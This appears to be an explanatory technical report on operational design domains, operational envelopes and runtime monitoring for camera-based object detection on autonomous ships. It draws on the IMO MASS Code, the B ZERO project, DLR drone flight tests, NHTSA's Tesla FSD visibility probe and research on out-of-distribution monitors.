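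Some of the code's wording blurs these states. It defines normal operation as operation within the OE, which should include a degraded state, and its paragraph on determining safe manning confirms that it does. But it also defines a degraded state as a deviation "in the normal operation or condition" of the ship. The chapter on system design uses "fallback state" for a system that continues at reduced performance, which would normally be a degraded state under the chapter on operational context. The definition of an unsafe state refers to a system outside "its" OE, although only the ship has an OE. The chapter on operational context gives the most usable reading, in which a system leaves its ODD and a ship leaves its OE.

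The code also requires owners to define and test the conditions for recovering from a fallback state, but not from a degraded state. If fog repeatedly clears for 30 seconds and then returns, the supply boat could keep switching between 10 and 5 knots. Its owners could require visibility to stay above the limit for ten minutes before the boat speeds up again.

### Where the envelope came from

*Towards approval of autonomous ship systems by their operational envelope* (Rødseth, Wennersberg and Nordahl, 2021) proposed the operational envelope (OE) to solve two problems with approving autonomous ships. Authorities tied approval to specific operations in a specific area, so moving or selling a ship could require a costly new approval. The road industry's ODD offered a more general description, but it left out the responsibilities of human operators, and the researchers expected most autonomous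 ships to depend on people for part of their control.

Rødseth and colleagues examined guidelines from the Norwegian Maritime Authority and five classification societies, the organisations that set technical rules for ships and inspect them. All but one set of guidelines required the area of operation as part of the basis for approval. Several did not explicitly require designers to document how the condition of the ship's systems affects its functions. Rødseth and colleagues argued that the guidelines should require this, because a function may work very differently after the ship loses a sensor.

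Their envelope is a set of states. Each state combines external conditions, such as wind and traffic density, with internal ones, such as which sensors work. The designer first breaks the ship's voyages into types of operation, called use cases. If $\mathbb{U}_i$ contains the states allowed in use case $i$, the envelope's state space is

$$\mathbb{O} = \bigcup_i \mathbb{U}_i.$$

In one example, a return voyage between the Norwegian ports of Orkanger and Trondheim has 20 legs and port operations, which reduce to six use cases.

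The designer then assigns responsibility for every function. For function $j$, such as navigation, the state space splits into regions $\mathbb{M}_{jk}$, and each region has its own division of tasks between people and automation:

$$\mathbb{O} = \bigcup_k \mathbb{M}_{jk}, \qquad \mathbb{M}_{jk} \cap \mathbb{M}_{jl} = \emptyset \ \text{ for } k \ne l$$

Every state must therefore belong to exactly one region for each function. (The published formula is weaker. It only rules out a state that belongs to all the regions at once, so two of three regions could still overlap, but the accompanying text requires them to be separate.)

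For the supply boat's lookout, one region covers states where the camera is within its ODD, and the automation uses both sensors. Another covers fog on the open route when the radar works, and the automation uses radar while the operator supervises. Fog in the harbour belongs to neither region, so it must lie outside the envelope. If the owners had left it inside, the gap in the assignment would have shown up before the boat sailed. The proposal also compares how long the automation can cope alone with how long an operator needs to take over.

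This formal structure gives a simple test for moving a ship. If every new use case fits inside one that the authority has already approved,

$$\forall j\ \exists i:\ \mathbb{U}_{2j} \subseteq \mathbb{U}_{1i} \quad \Rightarrow \quad \mathbb{O}_2 \subseteq \mathbb{O}_1,$$

then the new envelope lies inside the old one, and in principle the authority needs no further proof.

The subset test is not enough for a trained detector. Suppose the supply boat moves to another archipelago with the same ranges of visibility, waves and traffic density. Every named variable is within the approved limits, but the new waters have more kayaks, and the shore behind them is pale rock instead of forest, so the detector's recall may be much lower. The subset test works for functions whose performance depends only on the named variables. A camera-based detector also needs new images and a new measurement of recall.

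The term entered the IMO's work in June 2023, when the Maritime Safety Committee agreed on "Operational Envelope" as a working term, according to IACS (2026), the association of classification societies. IACS's *Definitions of terminology of MASS and autonomous systems* (2024) then proposed definitions to help the IMO write requirements for testing such ships. The adopted version retained human responsibilities, as well as a fallback state outside the envelope. However, it lists geographic area among the envelope's contents, so the envelope is no longer independent of geography. This gives up much of the flexibility that Rødseth and colleagues wanted, but it is safer for a ship that relies on a camera.

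The concept was still unsettled while the IMO was drafting the code. The University of Warwick's *Our journey cross domain safety assurance 2024* (2024) describes the ODD as widely adopted but acknowledges that further concepts such as the OE are needed. Lloyd's Register's *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS)* (2025), written with the university, criticizes ambiguities in the concept and proposes a refinement. Its OE extends the ODD with the configurations of the ship's systems, the transitions between states, and the allocation of tasks between people and automation.

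The adopted code includes the allocation of tasks and calls for a definition of the ship's functions and states. It covers transitions less well. For example, it has no rule for recovery from a degraded state. Lloyd's Register's refinement would help by treating "camera and radar" and "radar alone" as two configurations of the supply boat. The owners would then have to write down what makes the boat switch from each configuration to the other.

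### The B ZERO watch-free bridge

For an example of actual limits, the German B ZERO project is a good place to look. It aimed to leave the bridge of an existing, crewed ship without a watch for eight hours at a time. Ugé and Hochgeschurz, in *Learning to Swim*, describe a preliminary ODD with 15 factors, based on a literature search, a questionnaire for six project partners and two workshops. When a factor becomes critical, the system calls an officer, who either has to take over the watch immediately or evaluates the situation first. The factors most relevant to seeing other ships are these:

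| Factor | Critical value | Officer's response |
|---|---|---|
| Wind | Force 8 or more | Take over |
| Visibility | 3 nautical miles or less | Evaluate |
| Roll angle | 10° or more | Evaluate |
| Pitch angle | 25° or more | Evaluate |
| Roll and pitch period | Not yet defined | Evaluate |
| Traffic density | "Heavy", not yet defined | Take over |
| Lost radar target | Within 12 nautical miles, if the target's own position broadcasts are unavailable too | Evaluate |
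| Equipment failure | Any of 12 systems, including radar, satellite positioning and steering | Take over |

The remaining factors concern speed, water depth, the planned route, close encounters with other ships, and the time left before the ship reaches an area where the automation may not operate.

The list of critical equipment does not include a camera. This is reasonable if the ship finds other ships by radar and position broadcasts, in which case the visibility limit mainly reflects the needs of a human officer. Ugé and Hochgeschurz acknowledge that their ODD follows human capabilities much more than the limits of the system. They also note that visibility affects which collision rules apply, because the rules distinguish between ships that are in sight of each other and those that are not.

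These limits would not be enough for a ship that relies on a camera. They omit sun direction, the state of the window and the size of the target. They also set no limit on darkness, although Ugé and Hochgeschurz point out that at night only a ship's lights are visible and its heading is harder to judge. The limit on pitch angle is looser than the 20 degrees of tilt that Rethfeldt and colleagues required their camera system to tolerate. A camera also needs a limit on how fast the ship pitches. A ship that pitches 10 degrees to either side reaches a peak rate of 6 degrees per second if the period is 10 seconds, but 13 if it is 5. B ZERO had not yet defined its critical periods.

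Ugé and Hochgeschurz's limits for B ZERO are not entirely consistent. Their list of 15 factors has a visibility limit and no wave height, but elsewhere in the same work they give the safe operating limits as force 8 winds and 6-metre waves, with visibility and time of day "unrestricted". They also write that it is not yet clear how to measure visibility, so the system may be unable to tell when visibility has become critical.

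The master and selected personnel can adjust many of the critical values. This makes sense for a roll angle, which an experienced master who knows the ship can judge. But a master can learn little from experience at sea about the visibility at which a particular network stops detecting a grey boat. For a camera, a master should be free to tighten a limit but should need new test results to loosen it.

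B ZERO deals with some conditions during voyage planning, when people label parts of the route as unsuitable for the automation, for example shallow waters or areas where they expect bad weather. The officer takes over before the ship gets there, so nobody has to rely on the system to recognise the difficulty. The same approach would help a system that uses a camera.

Ugé and Hochgeschurz also convert the limits into a level of autonomy. They score each condition, draw the scores as points on the spokes of a wheel, connect the points and use the area of the resulting polygon. They acknowledge that nobody can recover the individual limits from the area. The area also depends on the order of the spokes. For five spokes, it is proportional to

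$$r_1r_2 + r_2r_3 + r_3r_4 + r_4r_5 + r_5r_1,$$

where the $r_i$ are the scores. Two scores of 5 and three of 1 give a sum of 37 if the high scores are next to each other and 21 if they are not. A ship could thus move to a different level of autonomy because someone redrew the chart. The level may be useful as a rough label, but developers need the individual limits to specify what a camera can handle.

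### Whether limits on wind and waves are enough

The MASS Code gives geographical boundaries and "the maximum wind speed and wave heights, etc." as examples of what to include in a system's ODD. These are not sufficient for a camera, although limiting wind and waves also limits spray, whitecaps and the motion of the ship. Restricting operation to winds no stronger than a light breeze would exclude many of the conditions in which cameras do badly.

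For such limits to suffice, every situation they allow would have to be inside the camera's ODD. With $W$ for wind speed and $H$ for wave height, the requirement is

$$\{c : W(c) \le W_{\max},\ H(c) \le H_{\max}\} \subseteq ODD_{\text{camera}}.$$

A foggy, windless morning on flat water meets any limits on wind and waves. If the camera can't handle fog, the requirement fails however low $W_{\max}$ and $H_{\max}$ are. The same is true of a calm night if the camera can't handle darkness. Limits on wind and waves alone are therefore insufficient for any camera whose ODD excludes a condition that can occur in calm weather.

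The annex to the code also suggests limits on visibility and on day or night, which deal with both of these cases. Even within these limits, the requirement fails on a clear evening when the boat heads into a low sun, or at noon when there is salt on the window. The owners could add limits for glare and salt too, but they would then be writing a specification for the camera.

The exception is a ship that doesn't need its camera for safety. If radar and position broadcasts reliably find every craft the ship can meet, the ship may stay within its OE when the camera fails, and limits written for the ship may be enough. This could be true of a large ship in the open ocean, but it seems unlikely for a boat that passes kayaks every day.

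### A draft specification for the supply boat's camera

The supply boat's existing limits are daylight, visibility of at least 2 kilometres and waves of at most 1 metre. A specification for the camera alone could look like this, with invented thresholds that the owners would replace once they had measured recall:

| Attribute | Draft limit | Measurable on board? |
|---|---|---|
| Daylight | At least 2,000 lux, averaged over one minute | Yes, with a light sensor |
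| Visibility | At least 2 km ahead, at a 5% contrast threshold | Partly: a sensor on the boat samples only the air around it |
| Sun direction | At least 45° from the heading when the sun is below 20° and the wind above 4 m/s | Yes, with a clock, position, compass and wind sensor |
| Camera motion | Rotation rate times exposure time at most 0.06°, or about one pixel | Yes, with a gyroscope and the camera's settings |
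| Waves | Significant height at most 0.4 m | Partly: software can estimate it from the boat's motion |
| Rain | At most 2.5 mm/h, averaged over one minute | Partly: spray can disturb the gauge |
| Window | At most 2% of the view obstructed, and nothing within 5° of the horizon | Partly: software has to infer it from the images |
| Equipment | At least 10 images per second, with the tested model and settings | Yes, with self-checks |
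| Ice | None on the water | No: the owners consult an ice chart |
| Target size | At least 10 pixels across at the required distance, at the network's input | No: nobody can measure a craft that the boat has not detected |
| Mix of craft | Kayaks make up at most one craft in ten | No: counting them would take a reliable detector |

Under the code, the system should be able to detect whether it is within its ODD, which it can't do for the last three attributes. Leaving them out would make the specification easier to monitor but less accurate about where the camera works. The owners can instead turn them into conditions that people check before departure, much as B ZERO labels parts of a route. For example, they could keep the boat in harbour from the first ice warning of the winter and route it away from the kayak club on summer weekends. They should also publish recall separately for kayaks.

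The boat's design has to account for how large targets appear in the image. A kayak pointing straight at the boat is 60 centimetres wide and spans at least 10 pixels only within 58 metres, a distance the boat covers in 11 seconds at 10 knots. A lens with four times the focal length would extend that distance to 230 metres but narrow the camera's field of view from 90 degrees to 28. The owners may therefore need a second camera or a lower speed, which they can work out before collecting any images.

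The camera's wave limit of 0.4 metres is much stricter than the boat's present limit of 1 metre. It is based on the height of the kayaker's head, which is 0.8 metres above the water. The highest waves can be nearly twice the significant height, so a limit of 0.4 metres keeps most crests below the kayaker's head. In 0.7-metre waves, the hull and engine would have no difficulty, but the camera would be outside its ODD. The boat could not carry on in a degraded state, because the radar can't be relied on to find a kayak among those waves either. Unless the owners find another way to detect kayaks, they would have to lower the whole boat's OE wave limit to 0.4 metres wherever people paddle.

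An inspector might not notice if the owners left a system's stricter limits out of the ship's operational envelope. The code's model record, which accompanies a ship's safety certificate, has space under "Operational Envelope" for the ship's environmental, geographical, operational and other limits, but no separate space for each system's ODD. The owners could enter "waves up to 1 metre" as the ship's limit and leave the camera's stricter limit in a design document. Attaching the camera specification to the record would let an inspector compare the two limits.

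## Monitoring the conditions themselves

An ODD monitor is a program that checks, while a system runs, whether current conditions meet the written specification. The code for autonomous ships and EASA's guidance for aircraft both call for this ability. The monitor measures the conditions rather than evaluating the detector's boxes. It preferably uses sensors other than the detector's camera, because glare or salt that misleads the detector could also mislead a monitor using the same camera.

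### From a reading to an alarm

At 20:40 on a July evening, the supply boat is heading 290° in a 6 m/s wind. The monitor uses the time and the boat's satellite position to calculate that the sun is 7 degrees above the horizon on a bearing of 305°, which is 15 degrees from the boat's heading. The draft specification requires at least 45 degrees between the sun's bearing and the heading when the sun is below 20 degrees and the wind is above 4 m/s, so the camera is outside its ODD. Glare can't corrupt this result, because the calculation doesn't use the camera. The owners could also do the calculation before departure and choose a different route home.

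The monitor has to check each reading before using it. A broken wind sensor may send nothing or repeat the same value for hours. The monitor should treat a missing or frozen reading as a violation, because such a reading is not evidence that the condition holds.

Single readings are also noisy. If 5% of visibility readings are wrongly below the threshold and the sensor sends one per second, the boat gets 180 false alarms an hour. Requiring three low readings in a row reduces this to about one every two hours if the errors are independent. The actual reduction is often smaller, because a splash on the sensor lasts several seconds and can cause consecutive errors.

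This persistence rule delays genuine alarms too. A ten-second rule costs 51 metres at 10 knots. That is acceptable for wind, but a camera that stops sending images should trigger the alarm at once. (SAE's note about lane lines that fade for a short stretch is in effect a persistence rule without a number.)

The rule for ending an alarm can use a separate threshold as well as a waiting time like the one for fog. For example, the alarm could start when the wind has been above 4 m/s for 30 seconds and end only when the wind has been below 3 m/s for five minutes. This prevents a wind that varies between 3.8 and 4.2 m/s from repeatedly switching the alarm on and off, but the boat sometimes stays in its degraded state in winds its camera could have handled.

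### A monitor in flight

*Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) describes an ODD monitor built and flown at the German Aerospace Center (DLR). The application is an air taxi that must not land while people are on the pad. In the tests, a six-rotor drone stood in for the taxi and mannequins for the people. A detector searched for the mannequins in images from a downward-facing camera.

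| Attribute | Aircraft's limits | Detector's ODD | What the monitor uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height above ground | 0 to 100 m | 20 to 50 m | Satellite position and a terrain map |
| Speed | 0 to 15 m/s | 0 to 10 m/s | Velocity from a flight controller |
| Camera angle | −45° to 45° | −10° to 10° | The aircraft's tilt, from the same controller |
| Area | The airfield | Four overlapping zones on the airfield | Satellite position |

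None of these measurements uses the image. Satellite navigation gives height relative to a standard model of the Earth's shape, so the monitor has to subtract the terrain height to get height above the ground. It takes the terrain height from a map, and any error in the map also affects the result.

A software switch marks the detector's boxes as trusted only if the ODD monitor finds no violation and a separate check of image statistics also passes. If either fails, in the design, the pilot sees a warning light and a count of images rejected in the last 30 seconds, and decides whether the problem is persistent enough to abort. Torens and colleagues discuss warning levels inside the limits and the danger of rapid switching, but they did not test the warning levels or a way to prevent the switching, and they had not yet connected the monitor to the autopilot.

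The dataset has 6,993 images recorded on twelve flights. A labelled random sample of 587 images contained 684 objects. Over the whole sample, the detector had a precision of 0.74 and a recall of 0.51. On the images within the ODD, precision was 0.96 and recall 0.87.

This is good evidence that the limits separate easier images from harder ones. It is weaker evidence of how much a monitor would help in service, because six of the twelve flights broke at least one limit on purpose. If only one person in twenty appeared outside the limits, overall recall would be at least 0.83 even without a monitor, so restricting the detector to its ODD would raise recall by at most four percentage points.

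The figures also don't show whether the limits are in the right places. Torens and colleagues set them from the available training data and engineering judgement. Their flight plan includes some comparisons that change only speed or height, such as 5 and 15 m/s at 20 metres, or 40 and 80 metres at the same speed. But they report only the pooled results, so we can't tell whether the detector still works well at 60 metres or starts to fail at 45.

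### A limit of 2,000 metres and an imperfect sensor

The supply boat's camera requires visibility of at least 2,000 metres. If the visibility sensor can be wrong by up to 20% in either direction, it may read 2,400 metres when the true visibility is 2,000. To catch every violation, the monitor has to raise the alarm at any reading below 2,400 metres.

This reduces operating time. Suppose that in a year the archipelago has 100 daylight hours with visibility between 2,000 and 2,400 metres, and another 120 with visibility between 2,400 and 3,000. The specification permits operation in all 220. If the sensor reads correctly, the boat loses 100 of these hours. If it reads 20% low, the boat loses all 220, because the sensor shows 2,400 metres when the true visibility is 3,000. If it reads 20% high, the boat loses none, but nobody on board knows which kind of sensor they have.

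If 20% is a typical error instead of a maximum, and the errors follow a bell curve with that standard deviation, then at a true visibility of 2,000 metres, 16% of readings are above 2,400 and raise no alarm. Reducing that share to 1% requires a threshold of about 2,930 metres. Averaging 16 readings would lower the threshold to about 2,230, but only if the errors are independent. Dirt on the sensor's lens shifts every reading in the same direction, so averaging does not remove that error.

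A mismatch in contrast thresholds can also keep the alarm from triggering, even when the hardware has no fault. If the sensor's software uses a 2% threshold instead of the specification's 5%, the sensor reports about 2,610 metres when visibility is at the 2,000-metre limit. That reading is above the 2,400-metre alarm level.

False alarms also add up across attributes. The draft specification has eight attributes that the boat can at least partly measure. If each is falsely in alarm 1% of the time, independently of the others, at least one is falsely in alarm about 7.7% of the time ($1 - 0.99^8$).

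Developers can partly avoid this drawback by measuring the detector's recall against readings from the same type of sensor rather than against the true visibility. If recall is good enough whenever the sensor reads at least 2,200 metres, they can set the alarm at that reading, because the test results already include the effect of the sensor's error. This works only if the sensor's errors in service are similar to those in the tests.

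### Fog that has not reached the mast

A typical visibility sensor sends a beam of light through a small volume of air next to it and measures how much the air scatters. From this it calculates the extinction coefficient $\sigma$, and then the visibility as though the air were the same everywhere. The camera's view depends on all the air between it and the target. The fraction of contrast that remains at distance $d$ is

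$$t = \exp\left(-\int_0^d \sigma(s)\,ds\right),$$

and the sensor measures only $\sigma(0)$, the value at the boat.

Suppose the visibility sensor on a boat's mast reads 6 kilometres, but visibility is only 200 metres in a fog bank that begins 800 metres ahead. A kayak is 200 metres inside the fog, so it is 1,000 metres from the boat. Based on the sensor's reading, an object at that distance should keep 61% of its contrast, but the kayak keeps only 3%. At 10 knots, the boat takes more than two and a half minutes to reach the fog, and until then the sensor correctly measures the air around the mast but does not detect the fog hiding the kayak.

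The error comes from where the sensor measures, so a more accurate sensor would not help. Shore sensors and other boats could warn of the fog, but only at their own locations.

The camera can supply part of the missing information without a trained model. Software can use the boat's chart and position to calculate where in the image a dark, wooded headland 2 kilometres away should appear, then compare the headland's brightness with that of the sky just above it. If the contrast has fallen below 5% of its value on a clear day, the average visibility along that line of sight is less than 2 kilometres.

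This check works only in daylight and towards suitable landmarks. It also can't distinguish fog from salt on that part of the window, but an alarm is warranted in both cases.

### When the camera has to report on itself

The boat relies on the images to determine the state of the window. In *Integrity Assessment of Maritime Object Detection Impacted by Partial Camera Obstruction*, Costa de Oliveira, Carrillo-Perez and colleagues measured how an obstruction close to the lens affects a ship detector. They used 200 images containing 672 ships from a harbour in Bremerhaven, and a detector trained on seven classes of ship from the same dataset.

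Software then covered part of every ship with an artificial patch. The patches came in five shades from nearly black to bright, started from five positions (left, right, top, bottom and centre) and covered between 20% and 90% of the ship's box. The researchers count 176 configurations, including one without a patch. Their listed settings would give 201, so they probably used seven patch sizes instead of eight. A detection counted as correct if the centre of the predicted box was within the ship's boundaries and the class was right.

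They summarized the results with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

The average score fell almost linearly, from about 0.9 without a patch to about 0.1 with the largest. False detections and wrong classes were most common when the patch covered 50 to 60% of the ship, and with larger patches the detector mostly found nothing. The score for cargo ships, however, stayed near 0.5 from 40% to 90% coverage, and the researchers could not explain why.

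Obstruction also changed the meaning of the confidence scores. With about 60% of a ship covered, correct detections had scores similar to those of wrong classifications in clear images. A threshold tuned with a clean window could therefore discard many correct detections once the window is dirty. Costa de Oliveira and colleagues suggest estimating the obstruction and using the measured F1 curve to decide how much weight to give the camera relative to other sensors.

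The percentages are shares of the ship's box, not of the window, so they can't be used to set the boat's limit on how much of the view may be obstructed. A small, distant craft is usually either completely behind an obstruction or completely clear of it. The 3-millimetre drop that affects 140 pixels of the supply boat's image could hide a 12-metre cruiser 200 metres away, which spans only 58 pixels. The patches were also opaque, whereas water mainly blurs. Finally, the F1 score counts a wrong class as an error, even though the boat would still steer around the ship.

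The study assumes that software can detect the obstruction. Earlier work by some of the same researchers suggested that it could do so using skewness, a measure of how lopsided the distribution of pixel brightness is. On a moving boat, a simpler clue is that salt on the window stays on the same pixels when the boat turns, while the sea and the shore move across the image.

### General-purpose models as condition sensors

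Other conditions are harder to reduce to a simple rule. A vision-language model takes an image and a written instruction and replies in text, so a developer could ask it whether a picture contains fog or standing water without training a network for each condition. Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026) tested this for road vehicles in *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*. They collected ten images for each of 232 ODD concepts, including road markings, signs, weather and hindrances such as hard-to-read signs. Each image had one correct label.

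The instructions made a large difference. GPT-4o found 40% of the correct labels when it received all the possible labels in one list. Recall rose to 59% when the researchers divided the list among five separate instructions, each for a different kind of expert, and to 73% when they also spelled out the steps of reasoning. Asking the model to re-examine its answers lowered recall to 36%. Having it classify the type of road first and then choose from the labels that fit that type lowered recall to 22%, probably because a mistake about the road ruled out the correct labels.

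Using the best instructions, they then compared four models:

| Model | Recall, all concepts | Recall, weather | Recall, hindrances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4o | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Molmo-72B | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.26 |

The weather column covers only 120 images, so Maverick's lead over GPT-4o is about six images. The researchers chose the instructions using the same images they used for the comparison, and selected images that show each concept clearly, mostly in daylight. Scores would probably be lower on images from a moving vehicle. All four models date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may do better.

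The main test can't measure false alarms, because each image has only one label even if it contains several concepts. In a second test, on street scenes with fewer and more common categories, Gemini had a recall of 0.977 but a precision of 0.71, so nearly three in ten of the elements it reported were wrong. Ünal and colleagues point out that a false alarm can cause an unnecessary fallback, which is dangerous in dense traffic.

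They conclude that a recall of 0.73 is too low for a stand-alone ODD sensor on board, but that the models could help people audit a route beforehand. That seems right. The supply boat has the further problem that its limits are numerical, and a label such as "fog" does not show whether visibility is 1,900 or 2,100 metres.

### One learned model as the limit on another

Suppose the boat's owners train a second network to recognise glare, fog and salt in the camera's images. This network also works only under certain conditions, so it has its own ODD. A third network that monitored the second would have the same problem.

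The second network can still be useful. Suppose that in frames with glare, the detector misses a kayak 60% of the time and the second network misses the glare 27% of the time. If their errors are independent, the kayak goes unnoticed without an alarm in 16% of these frames. If both networks tend to fail on the same frames, which is likely because they use the same image, the share could be as high as 27%, still far below the 60% without the second network.

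The 27% was itself measured under particular conditions. The second network might miss nearly all glare that is stronger than any in its test images. The owners would then have no alarm where they need one most, and they might take the monitor's silence to mean that the camera was working.

A learned monitor can use inputs other than images. *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* describes a way to learn monitors that use a sequence of observable quantities to predict whether a system is about to leave its ODD. On the boat, those quantities could be wind, heading and sun position. Using them makes the monitor and the perception model less likely to fail together, but the monitor still depends on having learned from the right examples.

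It also helps to require evidence that conditions are good. A monitor that has to detect fog before it stops the boat will raise no alarm if the image is too poor for it to recognise anything. If the monitor instead has to detect the headland before it lets the boat continue at full speed, a useless image leads to an alarm. This would cause more false alarms, and someone would have to check that the software doesn't falsely detect headlands in fog.

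### Tesla's reduced-visibility crashes

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is driver-assistance software that perceives the road only through cameras and that a human driver must supervise. When Tesla began to abandon radar in mid-2021, it added a "degradation detection system" meant to warn the driver when the cameras could no longer see well enough. In October 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, began investigating how FSD deals with reduced visibility.

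NHTSA closed the first stage of its investigation on 18 March with *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which records nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, Tesla's FSD software failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed additional crashes in similar surroundings, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

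Tesla began developing an update in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. Tesla has also said publicly that a technique it calls "direct photon counting" eliminates the effect of glare on the cameras.

NHTSA opened an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3.2 million Tesla vehicles and added six recent incidents that may be related. The agency is also concerned about the updated system, although it did not yet know when Tesla had deployed the update or to which vehicles. According to Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*, the agency has to carry out such an analysis before it can pursue a recall.

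NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), dated 2 July, asks Tesla to list any reduced-visibility conditions that the system cannot recognise, and to give the times between an obscurity coming into view, the system recognising it, the alert to the driver and the system disengaging. The request doesn't count rain or darkness that wipers or headlights can deal with as reduced visibility. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026), dated 6 August, extends the deadline for eight of Tesla's answers to 23 September but keeps the 12 August deadline for the questions about conditions and times. The investigation was still open then, and the defect remained an allegation.

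Nine crashes cannot give a failure rate for millions of vehicles. They are also a biased sample, because a timely warning usually prevents the crash that would have been reported, but NHTSA believes that limitations in Tesla's data and labelling could have led to under-reporting. The findings are therefore evidence that this kind of monitor can fail together with the detector it is meant to safeguard, but they don't show how often that happens.

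### Unlisted conditions and errors within the limits

Even with perfect sensors, an ODD monitor checks only the attributes on its list. For the last of their twelve flights, Torens and colleagues blurred the camera image by sticking three layers of transparent tape over the lens. The aircraft flew at 40 metres and 5 m/s with the camera pointing straight down, which satisfied the limits on height, speed and camera angle, and the list included nothing about the lens. Counting edges in the images easily separated this flight from those within the ODD, but this is a statistical check of the image rather than a way of monitoring the operating conditions.

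A monitor also can't detect errors the model makes while every condition on the list is met. Dario and colleagues note that ODD monitors may overlook such failures. Within the limits of the flight tests, the detector missed 13% of the labelled objects, and the monitor would have reported acceptable conditions for every one of them.

Adjusting the thresholds would not solve this, because the monitor's output depends only on the listed conditions. When the light, haze and waves are the same, the output is identical for an orange kayak that the detector finds and a grey one that it misses.

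## Monitoring the images and the model

The orange kayak and the grey one differ only in the image, so a monitor can tell them apart only by examining the image or what the detector computes from it. Researchers have proposed dozens of such monitors, mostly for models that assign a single class to a whole image. Some look for images unlike the training data, and others look for images that the model gets wrong.

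### Familiar images and correct outputs

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, define both targets. If $f(x)$ is the model's output for image $x$ and $\Omega(x)$ is the right answer, the model scope is

$$\mathcal{D}_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\}.$$

The in-distribution set $\mathcal{D}_{ID}$ contains all images from the same distribution as the training data. A perfect OMS monitor rejects exactly the images outside the model's scope $\mathcal{D}_f$, and a perfect OOD monitor rejects exactly those outside $\mathcal{D}_{ID}$. A new model trained on the same data has a different scope but the same in-distribution set.

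An image from a boat can contain several craft, so evaluating a detector requires a rule for when its output counts as right. Dario and colleagues count the output for an image as wrong if it misses even one object or includes even one false box.

The ODD, the in-distribution set and the model scope can overlap in eight ways, six of which are easy to imagine for the supply boat:

| Image | In the ODD | In distribution | In the model scope |
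|---|---|---|---|
| White motorboat at noon, found | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Grey kayak beside a pier, much like some in the training set, missed | Yes | Yes | No |
| Motorboat covered in a chequered advertisement, found | Yes | No | Yes |
| Drifting sauna, missed | Yes | No | No |
| Motorboat in 1.2-metre waves, from a trip the developers kept in the training set, found | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ferry in fog, found | No | No | Yes |

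Dario and colleagues draw the in-distribution set and the model scope entirely inside the ODD. They say they chose this because training data should represent the ODD and images from outside it should never reach the model. But when they audited the runway images, they found more than a third were outside the ODD, so real datasets don't always stay within it.

The edge of the in-distribution set is hard to locate. Guérin and colleagues brightened the test images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes such as ships and frogs. The model's accuracy was 93.7% on the original images, 80.4% at twice the brightness, 55.2% at three times and 37.9% at four. The data don't determine which of these steps leaves the distribution. The model scope has no such ambiguity, because an output is either right or wrong, but nobody on the boat has the right answer to check it against.

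### Changed appearance and new content

In a covariate shift, the images look different but their meaning does not change. Evening light, haze and a new camera all cause one. The distribution $p(x)$ changes while $p(y \mid x)$ stays the same, where $x$ is an image and $y$ is the right answer for it. Abrecht and colleagues point out that an ageing sensor can also change the images, even if conditions outside remain the same.

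In a semantic shift, the content is new. The drifting sauna, for example, is a new class of object. Dario and colleagues also count new attributes of familiar classes as semantic shifts, along with unusual interactions between objects, such as a motorboat carrying another motorboat on its deck.

The two kinds of shift affect a model differently and call for different monitors. A classifier can't correctly name an object whose class is missing from its list, but it may still correctly label many images whose appearance has changed, such as most of the CIFAR-10 pictures at twice the brightness. Simple statistics can reveal that an image is unusually dark, but recognising a sauna as new requires some interpretation of the scene.

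A strong change in appearance can also remove content from the image. If glare turns a kayak and the water around it equally white, the kayak is no longer visible, and annotators may disagree about whether it should still have a bounding box.

### Checks on the image alone

Dario and colleagues (2026) classify monitors by the information they use. An OOD monitor uses only the input, possibly with data from other sensors, and compares it with the training distribution. An OMS monitor reads the supervised model's internal values or outputs. The classification separates the two because a strange internal value could come from a strange image or from the model misreading an ordinary one, and the value alone doesn't show which.

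Their own OOD monitor reduces each image to four numbers. Brightness is the average pixel value. Saturation measures how far the colours are from grey. Entropy measures how widely the pixels are spread over the possible shades. If $p_k$ is the share of pixels with grey level $k$, the usual formula is

$$H = -\sum_{k=0}^{255} p_k \log_2 p_k,$$

which is 0 for a uniformly grey image and 8 if all 256 levels are equally common. The edge amount is the share of the image in which brightness changes sharply from one pixel to the next.

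The developers calculate these numbers for every training image and fit a curve called a beta distribution to each. They then choose limits that cut off the most extreme values, for example the lowest and highest 1%. During a trip, the monitor rejects an image if any of the four numbers is outside its limits:

$$\text{accept } x \iff q_j^{\text{low}} \le m_j(x) \le q_j^{\text{high}} \ \text{ for } j = 1,\dots,4.$$

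Suppose 98% of the boat's training images have a brightness between 0.30 and 0.70, and the alarm uses those values as its limits. An image at 0.82 sets off the alarm, whether or not the detector would have worked correctly on it. If four properties each have two limits set this way, up to 8% of ordinary images also set off the alarm.

These statistics capture little of an image's content. Randomly shuffling the pixels of a harbour photograph would change only the amount of edges, leaving brightness, saturation and entropy the same. The monitor also uses a single interval for each property, so, like a convex ODD, it accepts dusk even if all the training images come from midday and midnight.

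An autoencoder learns more about the structure of an image. This neural network compresses its input into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the input from the list. Developers train it only on familiar images, so it should rebuild those well and others badly. The monitor measures the difference between the image $x$ and the rebuilt version $\hat{x}$:

$$e(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert = \sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - \hat{x}_i)^2}.$$

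A common rule raises the alarm when $e(x)$ exceeds the mean error on the training data by more than three standard deviations.

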